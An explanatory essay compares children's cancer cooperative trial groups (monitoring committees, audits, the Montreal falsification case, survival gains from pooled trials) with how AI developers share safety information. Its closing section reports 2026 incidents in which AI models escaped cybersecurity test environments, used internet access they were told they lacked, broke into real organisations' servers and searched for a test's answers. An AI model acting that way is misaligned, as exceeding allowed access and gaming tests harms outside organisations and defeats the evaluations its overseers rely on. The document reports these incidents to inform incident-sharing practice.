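The doctors running a trial do not normally see how the two groups are faring. If they knew one treatment was ahead, they might stop enrolling patients or steer them away from the other. The comparison goes instead to a data monitoring committee, an independent panel that can recommend stopping the trial. The institute requires committee members to have no conflicts of interest and no part in leading the study. The committee for AALL1731 reviewed the data twice a year.

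The first planned analysis of whether blinatumomab worked came when 40% of the expected relapses, second cancers and deaths had occurred. Statisticians time such analyses by the number of these events because a child who joined last month and is still well provides little information. Caffrey reports 75 relapses and six deaths in remission at this point, which suggests the group had planned to wait for about 200 events before its final analysis.

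Checking a trial's results repeatedly before it ends raises the risk of a false alarm. If two treatments are equally good and a committee looks at the results five times, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the overall chance of at least one is about 14%. Committees therefore require much stronger evidence to stop at an early look than they would at the end. AALL1731 easily met such a standard. If blinatumomab had no effect, the chance of a result so favourable to it would have been less than one in 10,000.

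Gupta and colleagues estimate that 96.0% of the children on blinatumomab were alive and free of cancer after three years, compared with 87.9% of those on chemotherapy alone. The figures were 97.5% and 90.2% among children at average risk, and 94.1% and 84.8% among those at high risk. The committee recommended ending random assignment so that hospitals would stop assigning children to chemotherapy alone.

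The overall difference of 8.1 percentage points means doctors would have to treat about 12 children with blinatumomab to prevent one relapse, second cancer or death within three years. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 13 points. Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overstate the benefit, because they are more likely to stop when chance favours the new treatment. Half the children had been followed for less than two and a half years, so later relapses could still change the figures.

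Nearly all of blinatumomab's benefit came from preventing relapses in the bone marrow. Relapses confined to the brain and spinal fluid were about as common with the drug (nine) as without it (ten).

### Publication and changed practice

The group published the results in December 2024, less than six months after the data cut-off. The trial's co-chairs, Sumit Gupta and Rau, were the first two authors. Leading a trial thus brings a doctor much more visible credit than enrolling patients in it, which fits the complaint about "middle authors" at the National Academies workshop.

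Regulators had already widened their approval of blinatumomab in June 2024, based on evidence from other trials. Malcolm Smith of the National Cancer Institute told Phillips that the drug should now be part of initial treatment for most children with standard-risk disease. He advised against it for those at favourable risk, who have very little to gain.

Results from a cooperative group can reach patients quickly because the doctors who need to change their practice have often taken part in the trial. In 2008 O'Leary and colleagues estimated that 90% to 95% of American children under 15 with newly diagnosed cancer were seen at one of the group's hospitals. The hospitals also gain practice in giving the treatment. In a survey of these hospitals, the vast majority said most children on blinatumomab went home within a week and finished the 28-day drip there. Some smaller hospitals still kept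 every child in for all 28 days, and Rau named access for rural families as one of the biggest remaining problems.

### Membership, audits and penalties

Only hospitals that belong to at least one of the institute's networks can join the networks' trials, except for outside partners that the institute approves for a particular study. Main members are mostly large academic hospitals. Smaller hospitals can join as affiliates, and each works through a main member that trains and supervises it. Outside partners receive no money from the institute for taking part, and they too must have an approved audit plan.

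The group audits a new main member within 18 months of the hospital enrolling its first patient, and then at least once every three years. SWOG, a mainly adult group, keeps new members on probation until they pass that first audit. It also continues to audit hospitals that have left, because those hospitals have promised to follow their trial patients for life.

A typical audit team includes the group's research staff and a doctor or someone else who can judge medical decisions. Volunteers may take part, and the institute sometimes sends an observer. The team checks the ethics paperwork and the pharmacy, and compares what the hospital reported with patients' medical records. It must review the records of at least 10% of the patients enrolled since the last audit, rounding up, so a hospital with 12 new patients has at least two patients' records reviewed.

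The hospital learns at least four weeks before an audit which patients the auditors have chosen. This gives staff time to assemble the records, but it would also let a dishonest hospital alter them. On visits to larger sites, auditors therefore also choose at least one patient with a day's notice or none. They may limit this check to whether the patient gave consent and was eligible.

Auditors grade each deficiency they find as lesser, major or critical. A lesser deficiency makes little difference to the study. A major one makes the data questionable. Examples include a dose that is wrong by more than 10% and a reported response to treatment that nobody can verify. A critical deficiency, such as an unsigned consent form or giving the wrong drug, threatens patients' safety or rights, or the integrity of the data. Each part of the audit then receives an overall rating, and the National Cancer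 Institute specifies the required follow-up.

| Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A major deficiency, or several lesser ones | The hospital submits a plan to correct the problem |
| No plan within 45 days of the final audit report, plus five working days' grace | The hospital cannot enrol new patients |
| An "unacceptable" rating for any part of the audit | The group repeats the audit, normally within a year |
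| The same part "unacceptable" at two audits running | Probation, closer checks and possibly a mentor |
| A critical deficiency | Suspension of the lead doctor, the hospital or both |
| No improvement after repeat audits | The group may expel the hospital |

If an affiliate loses the right to enrol patients because its plan is late, its main member loses that right too. A large hospital therefore has good reason to check on the smaller ones it sponsors.

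The rules also reward hospitals for finding their own mistakes. A hospital with a major problem can still receive an acceptable rating if it found the problem, corrected it and documented the correction before hearing about the audit, and the problem has not recurred. The auditors must still record the problem. This also seems sensible for AI developers, who will be reluctant to look for faults if every discovery counts against them.

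### The Montreal falsification

Roger Poisson, a leading breast-cancer surgeon at St. Luc Hospital in Montreal, enrolled many patients in trials run by the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, an adult cooperative group based at the University of Pittsburgh. One of these trials, B-06, had changed how surgeons treated breast cancer. It found that women with early tumours survived just as long after a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and some surrounding tissue, as after removal of the whole breast.

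Between 1977 and 1990 Poisson falsified records to enrol women who did not meet the entry rules. According to Time's *Breast Cancer*, he kept two sets of files, labelled "true" and "false", and his office sent progress reports on one woman two years after her death. Poisson told the magazine that the irregularities were very minor and that a staff member had sent the reports on the dead woman without his knowledge.

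The institute had required on-site checks since 1982 and left most of them to the groups. The falsification went on for about eight years under this system. It came to light in June 1990, when staff in Pittsburgh noticed that one number on a document from St. Luc did not match. According to The Cancer Letter, they were puzzled but expected an innocent explanation. In September the group audited the hospital's records and found more discrepancies, along with irregularities in the women's consent forms.

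Poisson's role in the trials ended in February 1991. Two years later the federal Office of Research Integrity found that B-06 and 13 other studies contained his falsified data, as The Cancer Letter (1994) reported. Most patients heard nothing until the Chicago Tribune broke the story in March 1994, almost four years after the first discrepancy and more than a year after the official finding. By then the group had still not published a new analysis without the false data.

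The false data did not affect the main conclusion. The group's staff repeated the analysis with an average of 12 years' follow-up and published it in *Reanalysis and results after 12 years of follow up*. They also reported on audits of St. Luc and other participating hospitals. Lerner writes in *Bernard Fisher's Battle Against the Radical Mastectomy* that removing the 99 cases in question changed nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Lumpectomy Effectiveness Reaffirmed by 3 Studies* mentions only about half a dozen falsified cases, apparently because it counted just those in B-06.

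Pooling helped protect the result. B-06 had more than 2,100 patients, and Poisson had supplied about 16% of them, according to the Roanoke Times. Without his patients, the researchers would still have had more than 1,700. Random assignment probably helped too. Poisson falsified details to get women into the trial, and random assignment would have spread the ineligible women roughly evenly across the treatment groups. If he had falsified which women relapsed, he could have done much more damage.

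An audit of 10% of patients would not reliably have caught him. If a trial has six false records, an audit that size has only about a 47% chance of including at least one. With 22 false records the chance rises to 90%, but the auditors must still recognise the record as false, which is difficult when a doctor has prepared a second set of files. The institute acknowledges in its guidelines that deliberate fraud can be very hard to detect.

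The delay did more harm than the false data. Women who had chosen a lumpectomy because of the trial spent months in 1994 wondering whether they had made a mistake. The institute forced out Bernard Fisher, the surgeon who led the group, after signs that the group had also failed to report discrepancies at a second Montreal hospital. Investigators who visited its headquarters found that the group had stopped at least some of its auditing, according to the Cancer History Project (1994).

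Fisher's colleagues gave him standing ovations at a cancer conference that May, but the National Institutes of Health attached a "scientific misconduct" label to at least 88 papers that listed him as an author, including some opinion articles. The Cancer Letter's *Added indignity* (2019) objects that the only misconduct in the case was Poisson's. Fisher bore some blame for the delay, but a member's dishonesty can evidently do serious harm to whoever coordinates a pool.

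In April 1994 the institute proposed stricter rules for reporting fraud. Its current rules require a group to notify it immediately of any significant irregularity that the group reasonably suspects might be misconduct, without waiting for proof. Under these rules, the Pittsburgh staff would have had to notify the institute no later than the September 1990 audit.

Fraud matters especially in medicine because researchers can rarely repeat a large trial. AI evaluations are easier to repeat. If a developer reported a suspiciously good result, an outside tester could rerun the test, perhaps within days. But the tester would need the same version of the model, the same test cases and the same elicitation methods, so a pool of developers would have to keep these even after retiring the model.

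### Why competing hospitals follow the rules

Membership lets a hospital offer treatments that are hard to get elsewhere. Regulators had not approved blinatumomab for most newly diagnosed children until June 2024, so joining the AALL1731 trial was the main way for those with standard-risk disease to receive it early. A hospital barred from enrolling patients would have had to tell parents that a competing hospital nearby could offer their child a place in the trial.

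Hospitals and doctors also gain credit. The network credits each patient to the hospital that enrolled them, even if it is a small affiliate. Members of the Children's Oncology Group published more than 1,000 papers in its first eight years. But rewards for enrolment can tempt people to cheat. A Montreal colleague said Poisson was proud of putting most of his patients in trials, winning grants and seeing his name on papers.

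Money is probably a weaker motive. Hospitals receive a payment for each patient, but it may not cover the cost of the work, as the medical centre that left Laurence Baker's group found. St. Luc received about $1 million from the National Cancer Institute for Poisson's work, though most of this would have gone on research costs.

No hospital could have learned from its own patients alone whether blinatumomab worked, however carefully it followed them. If about 220 hospitals took part in AALL1731, each contributed an average of six or seven children to the randomized comparison over five years. Together they saw 75 relapses, or about one for every three hospitals, so most hospitals would have seen none.

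Because hospitals depend on one another in this way, suspension is a serious penalty for them. An AI developer suspended from a testing network could still test and sell its own models, so the network would need to offer its members something else they could not do without.

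## How much of the rise in survival came from pooling?

When the first cooperative group formed, fewer than one in ten children with cancer survived long term. By 2008 nearly eight in ten did, and O'Leary and colleagues, writing for the Children's Oncology Group, called the fall in deaths "directly related to cooperative group clinical research". The rise alone doesn't prove this, because drugs, scans and hospital care improved over the same decades. A single hospital, rather than a cooperative group, showed that doctors could cure about half of children with leukaemia. The groups probably deserve most of the credit for the smaller improvements that followed, and for showing which treatments children could safely do without.

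### The first leukaemia trials

The early groups ran good trials but cured few children. *A comparative study of two regimens of combination chemotherapy in acute leukemia* (Frei, Holland and colleagues, 1958) compared two ways of combining drugs. *The Effect of 6-Mercaptopurine on the Duration of Steroid-induced Remissions* (Freireich, Gehan and colleagues, 1963) reported a later trial at 11 hospitals, in which some of the same doctors took part.

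Doctors at the time usually tried new drugs on patients who had stopped responding to the established ones. Many of these patients died during treatment, and it was hard to tell a drug's side effects from the symptoms of active leukaemia. The 11 hospitals instead tested 6-mercaptopurine on patients in remission. All the patients first took a steroid, and the 62 who responded were then randomly assigned 6-mercaptopurine or a placebo. Complete remissions lasted a median of 33 weeks on the drug and 9 weeks on the placebo. The statisticians compared patients in pairs, one on each treatment, and needed only 21 pairs to show that the drug prolonged remission.

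The patients who started on the drug lived a median of 54 weeks, compared with 44 for those who started on the placebo, but the difference was not significant. The placebo patients switched to the drug when they relapsed, so they still received most of its benefit, only later.

Pooling mainly saved time in this trial. The hospitals enrolled 97 patients in about a year, 27 of them at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. About two-thirds of patients responded to the steroid, so Philadelphia could have found 21 pairs alone in a little over two years. But seven of the 11 hospitals enrolled four patients or fewer, and a hospital enrolling three a year would have needed about 20 years.

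Pooling produced faster answers, but at first it did not help children live longer. O'Leary and colleagues cite a survey of 1,770 children whom the first cooperative group treated for leukaemia between 1957 and 1964. Those with the lymphoid type, now the most curable, survived a median of 278 days. That was no better than the median of about a year that doctors had reached by the mid-1950s, before the group had finished its first trial.

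### St. Jude and the first cures

In 1962 Donald Pinkel became the first director of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis. At the time, doctors usually gave leukaemia drugs one after another, and each worked only temporarily. According to the Cancer History Project, Pinkel and his colleagues saw four obstacles to a cure: drug resistance, drug toxicity, relapse in the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and pessimism. Their programme, Total Therapy, combined several drugs with radiotherapy and injections into the spinal fluid to kill leukaemia cells that ordinary chemotherapy did not reach.

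The fifth Total Therapy study admitted 35 children in 1967 and 1968. Twenty years after treatment ended, 18 of them were alive and had never relapsed. With so few children, the true cure rate could have been anywhere from about 36% to 67%. But almost every child with the disease had died before, so the improvement was clear without a large trial. Sidney Farber's first remissions in 1948 had been just as clear. The James Lind Library's *Observations of unprecedented remissions following novel treatment for acute leukemia in children* describes them as an effect too dramatic for bias to explain.

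Survival in the wider population then rose abruptly. *Childhood cancer survival trends in Queensland 1956-80* follows four successive groups of Australian children. Five-year survival from acute lymphoblastic leukaemia was 2.2% and then 6.6% in the two groups diagnosed by 1972, and 45% and then 48% in the two diagnosed from 1973 to 1980. American hospitals had already been running cooperative trials for more than 15 years, so the timing of this jump fits the St. Jude results much better than the founding of the cooperative groups. Hospitals had also learned to prevent fatal bleeding by transfusing platelets, which help blood clot, so children could survive harsher chemotherapy.

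St. Jude drew on other groups' work, however. Pinkel was an author of both the 1958 and the 1963 trials, so he had helped to run cooperative studies before he set out to cure the disease. The American Society of Hematology's *Curing Pediatric Acute Lymphocytic Leukemia* also describes earlier trials of drug combinations, from 1949 to 1954, in which patients lived longer but all died, usually within a year. Total Therapy built on what doctors had learned about the drugs from those trials.

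St. Jude was also unusually large. *Treatment of acute lymphoblastic leukemia* (Rivera, Pinkel and colleagues, 1993) reviewed 1,702 children treated there since 1962. The hospital took in 358 of them between 1984 and 1988, or about 72 a year, when many hospitals saw only a handful. Among those 358, the share expected to survive without a relapse or other treatment failure reached 71%. The risk of failure had fallen by roughly half from each treatment period to the next.

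The cooperative groups tested and refined what St. Jude had found. O'Leary and colleagues describe a Children's Cancer Group trial in the early 1970s that examined how long treatment should last and how to prevent relapse in the brain. Radiation to the head worked, but later studies found that it impaired children's thinking. The group gradually replaced the radiation with injections into the spinal fluid for all but the most aggressive cases.

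An AI developer might likewise make a very large safety advance alone, because the effect would be obvious in its own tests. Other developers would benefit only if the first one published its method, as St. Jude did.

### From 84% to 90%

The later gains in leukaemia survival were smaller and are easier to connect to cooperative trials. In 2012 doctors published survival figures for 21,626 children and young people in 36 leukaemia trials run by the Children's Oncology Group and its predecessors. Five-year survival rose from 83.7% for those diagnosed in 1990–1994 to 87.7% in 1995–1999 and 90.4% in 2000–2005. The risk of dying within five years fell by about 41% between the first and last of these periods.

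Stephen Hunger, an investigator on the study, told ecancer that the improvement came from "using existing drugs better" (*Largest ever study of childhood ALL shows improving survival*, 2012), so new drugs do not seem to explain it. Cooperative groups look for better doses, schedules and combinations of old drugs, work that drug companies have little reason to pay for.

Better hospital care also directly explains little of the rise in survival. Between the first period and the last, the share of patients who died within five years fell by 6.75 percentage points. Fewer deaths after a relapse or second cancer accounted for 5.6 points, and fewer deaths from treatment for only 0.6. Better care may still have helped indirectly, by making intensive chemotherapy safer to give.

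Random assignment provides the best evidence that the trials themselves raised survival. One Children's Cancer Group trial compared two steroids, prednisone and dexamethasone, in children at lower risk. The children on dexamethasone did significantly better, and because treatment was assigned at random, healthier patients or better nursing could not easily explain the difference. Other trials showed the benefit of a second round of intensive chemotherapy, a method the group had adopted from German doctors. Treatments that did best in one generation of trials became the standard for comparison in the next.

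Pooling did not help everyone. Five-year survival among infants under a year old was 47.9% in the early 1990s and 53.2% in 2000–2005, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups had given infants much stronger chemotherapy. Fewer then died after a relapse, but deaths from treatment rose from 3.9% to 13.9%, which cancelled most of the benefit.

Other countries made similar progress. *Progress against childhood and adolescent acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in the Netherlands, 1990–2015* gives five-year survival of 80% for patients diagnosed in 1990–1994 and 91% for those diagnosed in 2010–2015. This does not show what would have happened without pooling, because Dutch hospitals run joint trials too. Almost all countries with high survival have had groups that run joint trials, so no country offers a clean comparison. In the United States, survival among children under 15 rose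 from 73% for those diagnosed before 1990 to about 93% for those diagnosed since 2010. Using the results of the blinatumomab trial, AALL1731, should raise it further.

### Learning which children need less treatment

Surgeons could already cure many children with Wilms' tumour, especially if it had not spread beyond the kidney, so doctors wanted to know how much further treatment each child needed. The National Wilms' Tumor Study began investigating this in 1969. According to *Management of Wilms' tumor*, more than 250 centres eventually joined and enrolled roughly 70% to 80% of patients in participating countries.

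The first study registered 606 children and randomly assigned 359. Children under two whose tumours had been completely removed by surgery all took actinomycin D, and they did as well without radiotherapy as with it. In older children, the relapse rates suggested that radiation might still help, so doctors could not abandon it for everyone. For tumours that had spread within the abdomen, actinomycin D and vincristine together worked better than either drug alone.

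The study also gave Bruce Beckwith enough tumours to find the high-risk types that his central review became known for. *Histopathology and prognosis of Wilms tumors* (1978) reports on 427 of them. In 25, the cells looked severely abnormal, and another 24 consisted mostly of tissue resembling a sarcoma, a cancer of connective tissue. Of these 49 children, about a ninth of the total, 28 died of their tumour, compared with 26 of the other 378.

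A hospital with four new cases a year would have seen one of these high-risk tumours about every two years. Smaller studies from the same period were limited by how few cases they had. *Histologic grading of Wilms' tumor as potential prognostic factor* (1978) examined 26 patients, about three of whom would have had high-risk tumours if these were as common as in the national study. The researchers found that children whose tumours looked more like normal kidney tissue had a better cure rate, but they could have said little about rare types. In Britain, Lawler, Marsden and Palmer studied 104 tumours in *Histopathological study of the first Medical Research Council Nephroblastoma Trial*. One feature of the tissue seemed important, but they had too few examples to be sure.

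In later studies, researchers tried to reduce treatment for children with a good outlook. *Treatment of Wilms' tumor. Results of the Third National Wilms' Tumor Study* reports on 1,439 children, including 607 whose tumours were at the earliest stage and of a favourable type. The hospitals gave these 607 children either ten weeks or six months of chemotherapy, and 96.5% were alive after four years.

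For more advanced tumours of the favourable type, the hospitals assigned radiotherapy and chemotherapy separately, so each child helped answer two questions. *Results of two radiation therapy randomizations* (1991) reports no significant difference in survival between children with stage II tumours who received radiotherapy and those who did not. For stage III tumours, half the usual dose of radiation appeared to work as well as the full dose.

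Even in a national study, with about 300 children on each course of chemotherapy, the researchers could reliably have detected a fall in survival from 96.5% to 91% but might well have missed a fall to 94%. To show that a shorter treatment is nearly as good, doctors must rule out a small difference, which takes more patients than showing that a new drug is much better.

Survival rates leave out much of the benefit of this work. *The treatment of Wilms' tumour* (2000), a report on a British study, says that the outlook had improved steadily until the early 1980s but relatively little since. With more than 80% of children surviving long term, doctors had turned to reducing the harm from treatment. A similar change in leukaemia seems to have spared many survivors serious illness. In *Reduced morbidity and mortality in survivors of childhood acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, researchers followed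 survivors for 20 years and found that 22.5% of those treated in the 1970s developed severe chronic conditions, compared with 11.0% of those treated for standard-risk disease in the 1990s. The 1970s group also included higher-risk patients, which may explain part of the gap.

### Tumours that improved less

Pooling has done less for some other cancers. *The Intergroup Rhabdomyosarcoma Study Group (IRSG)* (Raney, Maurer and colleagues, 2001) reports that five-year survival rose from 55% to 71% among 4,292 patients in studies from 1972 to 1997. Central review covered the tumour samples, surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy.

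The doctors learned that some extra treatments did not help. Data on 1,431 patients showed no benefit from adding doxorubicin, which can damage the heart, to the standard three drugs for more advanced disease. Cisplatin, etoposide and ifosfamide did not significantly improve survival for these patients either, and two daily sessions of radiotherapy controlled tumours no better than one. Surgeons also found that they could usually save a child's eye or bladder. Without the trials, many hospitals might have added the extra drugs in the hope that they worked.

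Survival changed little for children whose tumour had already spread to distant parts of the body. *Outcome for Children with Metastatic Solid Tumors over the Last Four Decades* reports survival of 20% in the first study, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 39% in the fourth. The fourth figure is for survival after three years and the third is for survival after five, so some of the apparent gain comes from measuring survival earlier.

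Better scans can also make survival appear to improve. Suppose 80 of 100 children with localised tumours survive, as do 20 of 100 whose tumours have spread. A new scanner then finds hidden spread in ten of the "localised" children, four of whom will survive, so doctors move these ten to the other group. Survival is now 76 out of 90, or 84%, for localised tumours, and 24 out of 110, or 22%, for those that have spread. Both rates have gone up, but the same 100 children survive. Figures that combine all stages, such as the rise from 55% to 71%, avoid this problem, though they can still change if a later study enrols healthier patients.

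Vietti and colleagues reduced that second risk in their analysis of the Pediatric Oncology Group's trials by comparing only trials with the same entry rules. They found significant improvement in eight of the ten disease categories, which included four kinds of leukaemia and four of lymphoma. They could show that children in later trials did better, but not how much of the improvement came from the treatments the group had tested.

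Cooperation has achieved least where doctors had no effective drug to start with. Diffuse midline glioma, a brain tumour that often grows in the brainstem, still kills nearly every child who has it, usually within about a year. Surgeons cannot remove it from the brainstem because it grows among the nerves that control breathing, and decades of trials have mostly shown which drugs do not work. Pooling patients lets hospitals compare treatments faster, but they still need an effective treatment to test.

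### Inside and outside trials

If cooperative trials save lives, we might expect children who join them to do better than those who don't. In the American leukaemia trials of 2000–2005, 91.4% of US patients under 15 survived five years. In a national cancer registry, which covers patients in and out of trials, the figure was 87.5% for nearly the same period. About 56% of American children with the disease joined a trial, so if the children in the two datasets were otherwise similar, survival outside trials would have been about 83%.

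The children in the trial and those in the registry probably were not similar. A child who is too ill to join a trial, or who dies within days of diagnosis, appears in the registry but not in the trial. The regions the registry covered were also more urban than the country as a whole and had more residents born abroad. Reviews that compare trial patients with similar patients outside trials, mostly adults, have not settled whether taking part is itself beneficial.

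Comparing children inside and outside trials would not measure the full value of pooling, because a child outside a trial usually receives the treatment that did best in the previous one. If every hospital adopted that treatment immediately, both groups might do equally well, even though all of them owed their treatment to pooled research.

Survival among patients aged 15 to 19 was 74.5% in the children's leukaemia trials and 61.1% in the registry, a much wider gap than for younger children. Many teenagers outside the trials went to adult hospitals, which used different and often less intensive protocols. The hospital they went to, and so the treatment they received, probably mattered more than whether they were in a trial.

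Survival depends on good care as well as a good protocol. *Evaluation of factors leading to poor outcomes for pediatric acute lymphoblastic leukemia* reports five-year survival of 66% among 2,116 patients in Mexico. In the first phase of treatment alone, 9.1% died, and infections were common. In the North American trials of 2000–2005, treatment killed only 1.6% within five years. If Mexican hospitals had cut early deaths to that level, and the extra survivors had fared like the rest, five-year survival would have risen to only about 71%. The remaining gap with the North American trials must have other causes, such as relapse, which affected about a fifth of the Mexican patients, and families abandoning treatment.

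High enrolment lets the children's groups fill trials from fewer eligible patients than adult groups need. In the United States, more than 90% of eligible children aged five and under join a trial when one is open. The share falls to about 50% at ages 10 to 15 and to 15–25% at ages 15 to 19. A trial that needs 864 patients must find 1,440 eligible ones if 60% agree to join, but more than 17,000 at the adult rate of about 5%.

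### Years to open a trial

Pooling also makes research slower to start. Dilts and colleagues studied the process of opening 13 large trials at Cancer and Leukemia Group B, a mainly adult cooperative group. According to *Increasing operational and scientific efficiency in clinical trials*, getting from first concept to an open trial took more than 370 processes and a median of 784 days, with a range of 537 to 1,130 days.

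Part of this burden falls on any medical research. *Do we want more cancer patients on clinical trials* reports that even a small trial at one hospital must satisfy several scientific and ethical committees, and that many researchers call the process "traumatic" or "nightmarish". Some promising young doctors told its author that they would stay in the laboratory instead. Cooperative groups were also short of money. They received about $150 million a year, or 3% of the National Cancer Institute's budget, and the amount had not grown for years.

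Many trials that opened never produced an answer. In its 2010 review of the cooperative groups, the Institute of Medicine estimated that about 40% of the National Cancer Institute's trials were never completed. Many of them enrolled too few patients. An unfinished trial uses up staff time and money, and its patients accept the risks of an experiment that teaches doctors little.

In 2008 the National Cancer Institute set up a working group on delays. It gave each step a target date, let several steps run at the same time and simplified the review of contracts and budgets. A central ethics board also meant that hospitals didn't each have to repeat the same review. By 2020 the institute would drop a large trial that had not reached enrolment within 540 days of the institute's first evaluation of the concept. This limit is about eight months shorter than the old median, but no shorter than the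 time taken by the quickest of the 13 trials that Dilts and colleagues studied.

### What one large hospital could have learned alone

St. Jude's patient numbers give a rough idea of what a single hospital could have achieved without the groups. The table uses the earlier sample-size formula and assumes that every new leukaemia patient joins the trial. St. Jude had about 72 such patients a year in the mid-1980s, and the national groups enrolled about 1,200 a year between 2000 and 2005.

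| What doctors want to show | Children needed in total | St. Jude alone | National groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rises from 10% to 50% | 34 | 6 months | 10 days |
| Survival rises from 80% to 90% | 392 | 5½ years | 4 months |
| Survival rises from 90% to 95% | 864 | 12 years | 9 months |
| Less treatment does not lower survival from 95% to 92.5% | About 2,900 | 41 years | 2½ years |

St. Jude was therefore able to find the first cures without a network. It could probably have continued alone for some time, since it raised its own results to 71% without pooling patients with other hospitals. But as survival approached 90%, each further question would have taken it a decade or more to answer, even for leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer. For Wilms' tumour or rhabdomyosarcoma, which are rarer, even a very large hospital would have run short of patients much sooner.

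Pooling was most clearly necessary for the last ten or so percentage points of leukaemia survival, the discovery of rare high-risk tumours and the reductions in treatment. Platelet transfusions, better scans and the original drugs would probably have arrived without it, though the groups helped doctors learn how to use the drugs. The rise in leukaemia survival from about 50% to 80% is harder to attribute, because St. Jude and the groups were improving treatment at the same time and borrowing from each other.

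Pooling may help AI developers most with the problem in the table's last row. A developer that wants to remove a slow or expensive safeguard has to show that dangerous failures will not become more common, and its own tests may miss the cases where the safeguard mattered.

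## Which incidents do AI developers share, and with whom?

When a side effect at one hospital matters to the rest of a trial, the cooperative group notifies every site. AI developers have no general duty to warn each other, but in March 2025 six of them signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The agreement faced its hardest challenge so far in 2026, when models from four of the six companies broke into real organisations' computer systems during safety tests.

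### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders intended it to give companies a secure way to exchange information about risks. The agreement still took 20 months, partly because the companies' lawyers had to settle what rivals could tell each other and with what legal protection.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share:

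- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt the data a model learns from
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models, and who may be behind them
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control.

The Forum acts as a go-between for its members. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies. Members now exchange material confidentially through systems that the Forum designed to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. They may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving evaluations, safeguards or plans for handling incidents. A company that receives a rival's jailbreaks may therefore test its own model with them, but may not use them to make a more attractive product.

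In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures under an information-sharing agreement. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and computer security requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. It planned to invite other frontier developers to take part.

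Outsiders cannot check how well this works. The update doesn't give the number of reports, a breakdown by company or an example of one developer fixing a flaw because another had warned it. A member could use the others' reports without contributing any of its own, and the public would not find out. In a cooperative group, by contrast, a hospital that contributes little is easy to spot because the group counts the patients each hospital enrols and audits the records. The agreement also leaves out some important developers, including xAI and all the Chinese companies.

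### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which everyone both gives and receives information. Incident reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition, and the law usually requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

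If a developer discovers that a model has broken into another company's system, it can respond by stopping the test and telling the victim, report the incident by notifying a regulator, and share it by warning other developers that their models might do the same. A developer that responds and reports well can still leave its competitors exposed to the same problem if it doesn't warn them.

The Forum wants to keep sharing separate from mandatory reporting, because companies would say less if telling a competitor about a near miss automatically obliged them to tell a regulator. It therefore favours narrow legal definitions of a reportable incident and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. Its members would benefit from having fewer legal duties, but the reasoning is plausible. In slides for a workshop in May 2026, the Forum said that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

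### Sharing to stop copying

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were also using the Forum to share information to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one to acquire some of its abilities cheaply. The American companies' terms of service forbid competitors to do this.

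Copying is partly a safety problem. Meserole, who directs the Forum, told a US House subcommittee that a copied model gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole also warned that criminals can use such models freely once their makers release them. But copying also takes customers from the original developer, and a company can share evidence of it without admitting fault.

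Developers also seem fairly willing to share information about people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Here too, the wrongdoer is an outsider, and a developer has much more to lose by telling competitors that its own model misbehaved.

This evidence does not establish that developers share most readily what protects their business. The Forum publishes no figures for comparing the categories, and the jailbreaks that members exchange expose weaknesses in their own products. The incidents of 2026 are a better test because they embarrassed the companies that had to disclose them.

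### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its models had escaped from a test environment and searched for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

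OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. All six involved tests built by Irregular, a security company that several developers hire. In these tests, models had to find hidden information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

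Similar cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google soon came to light, all from tests run by Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident after giving the models internet access on purpose.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who made it public, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Irregular test) | January | August, by Anthropic | Anthropic, 9 September |
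| Anthropic: three other models (Irregular tests) | April onwards | 23–24 July, by Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Google: Gemini models (Irregular test) | May | Google knew by the end of July | Google, 18 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Unapproved internet access from May; break-in in July | Early signs in late May; security alert on 19 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| OpenAI: one website (Irregular test) | OpenAI gave no date | 29 July, when Irregular told OpenAI | OpenAI, 4 August |
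| Meta: one company (Irregular test) | Date unclear | Date unclear | Meta, 5 August |
| AISI: models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 25–28 July | 28 July, by AISI | AISI, by 4 August |

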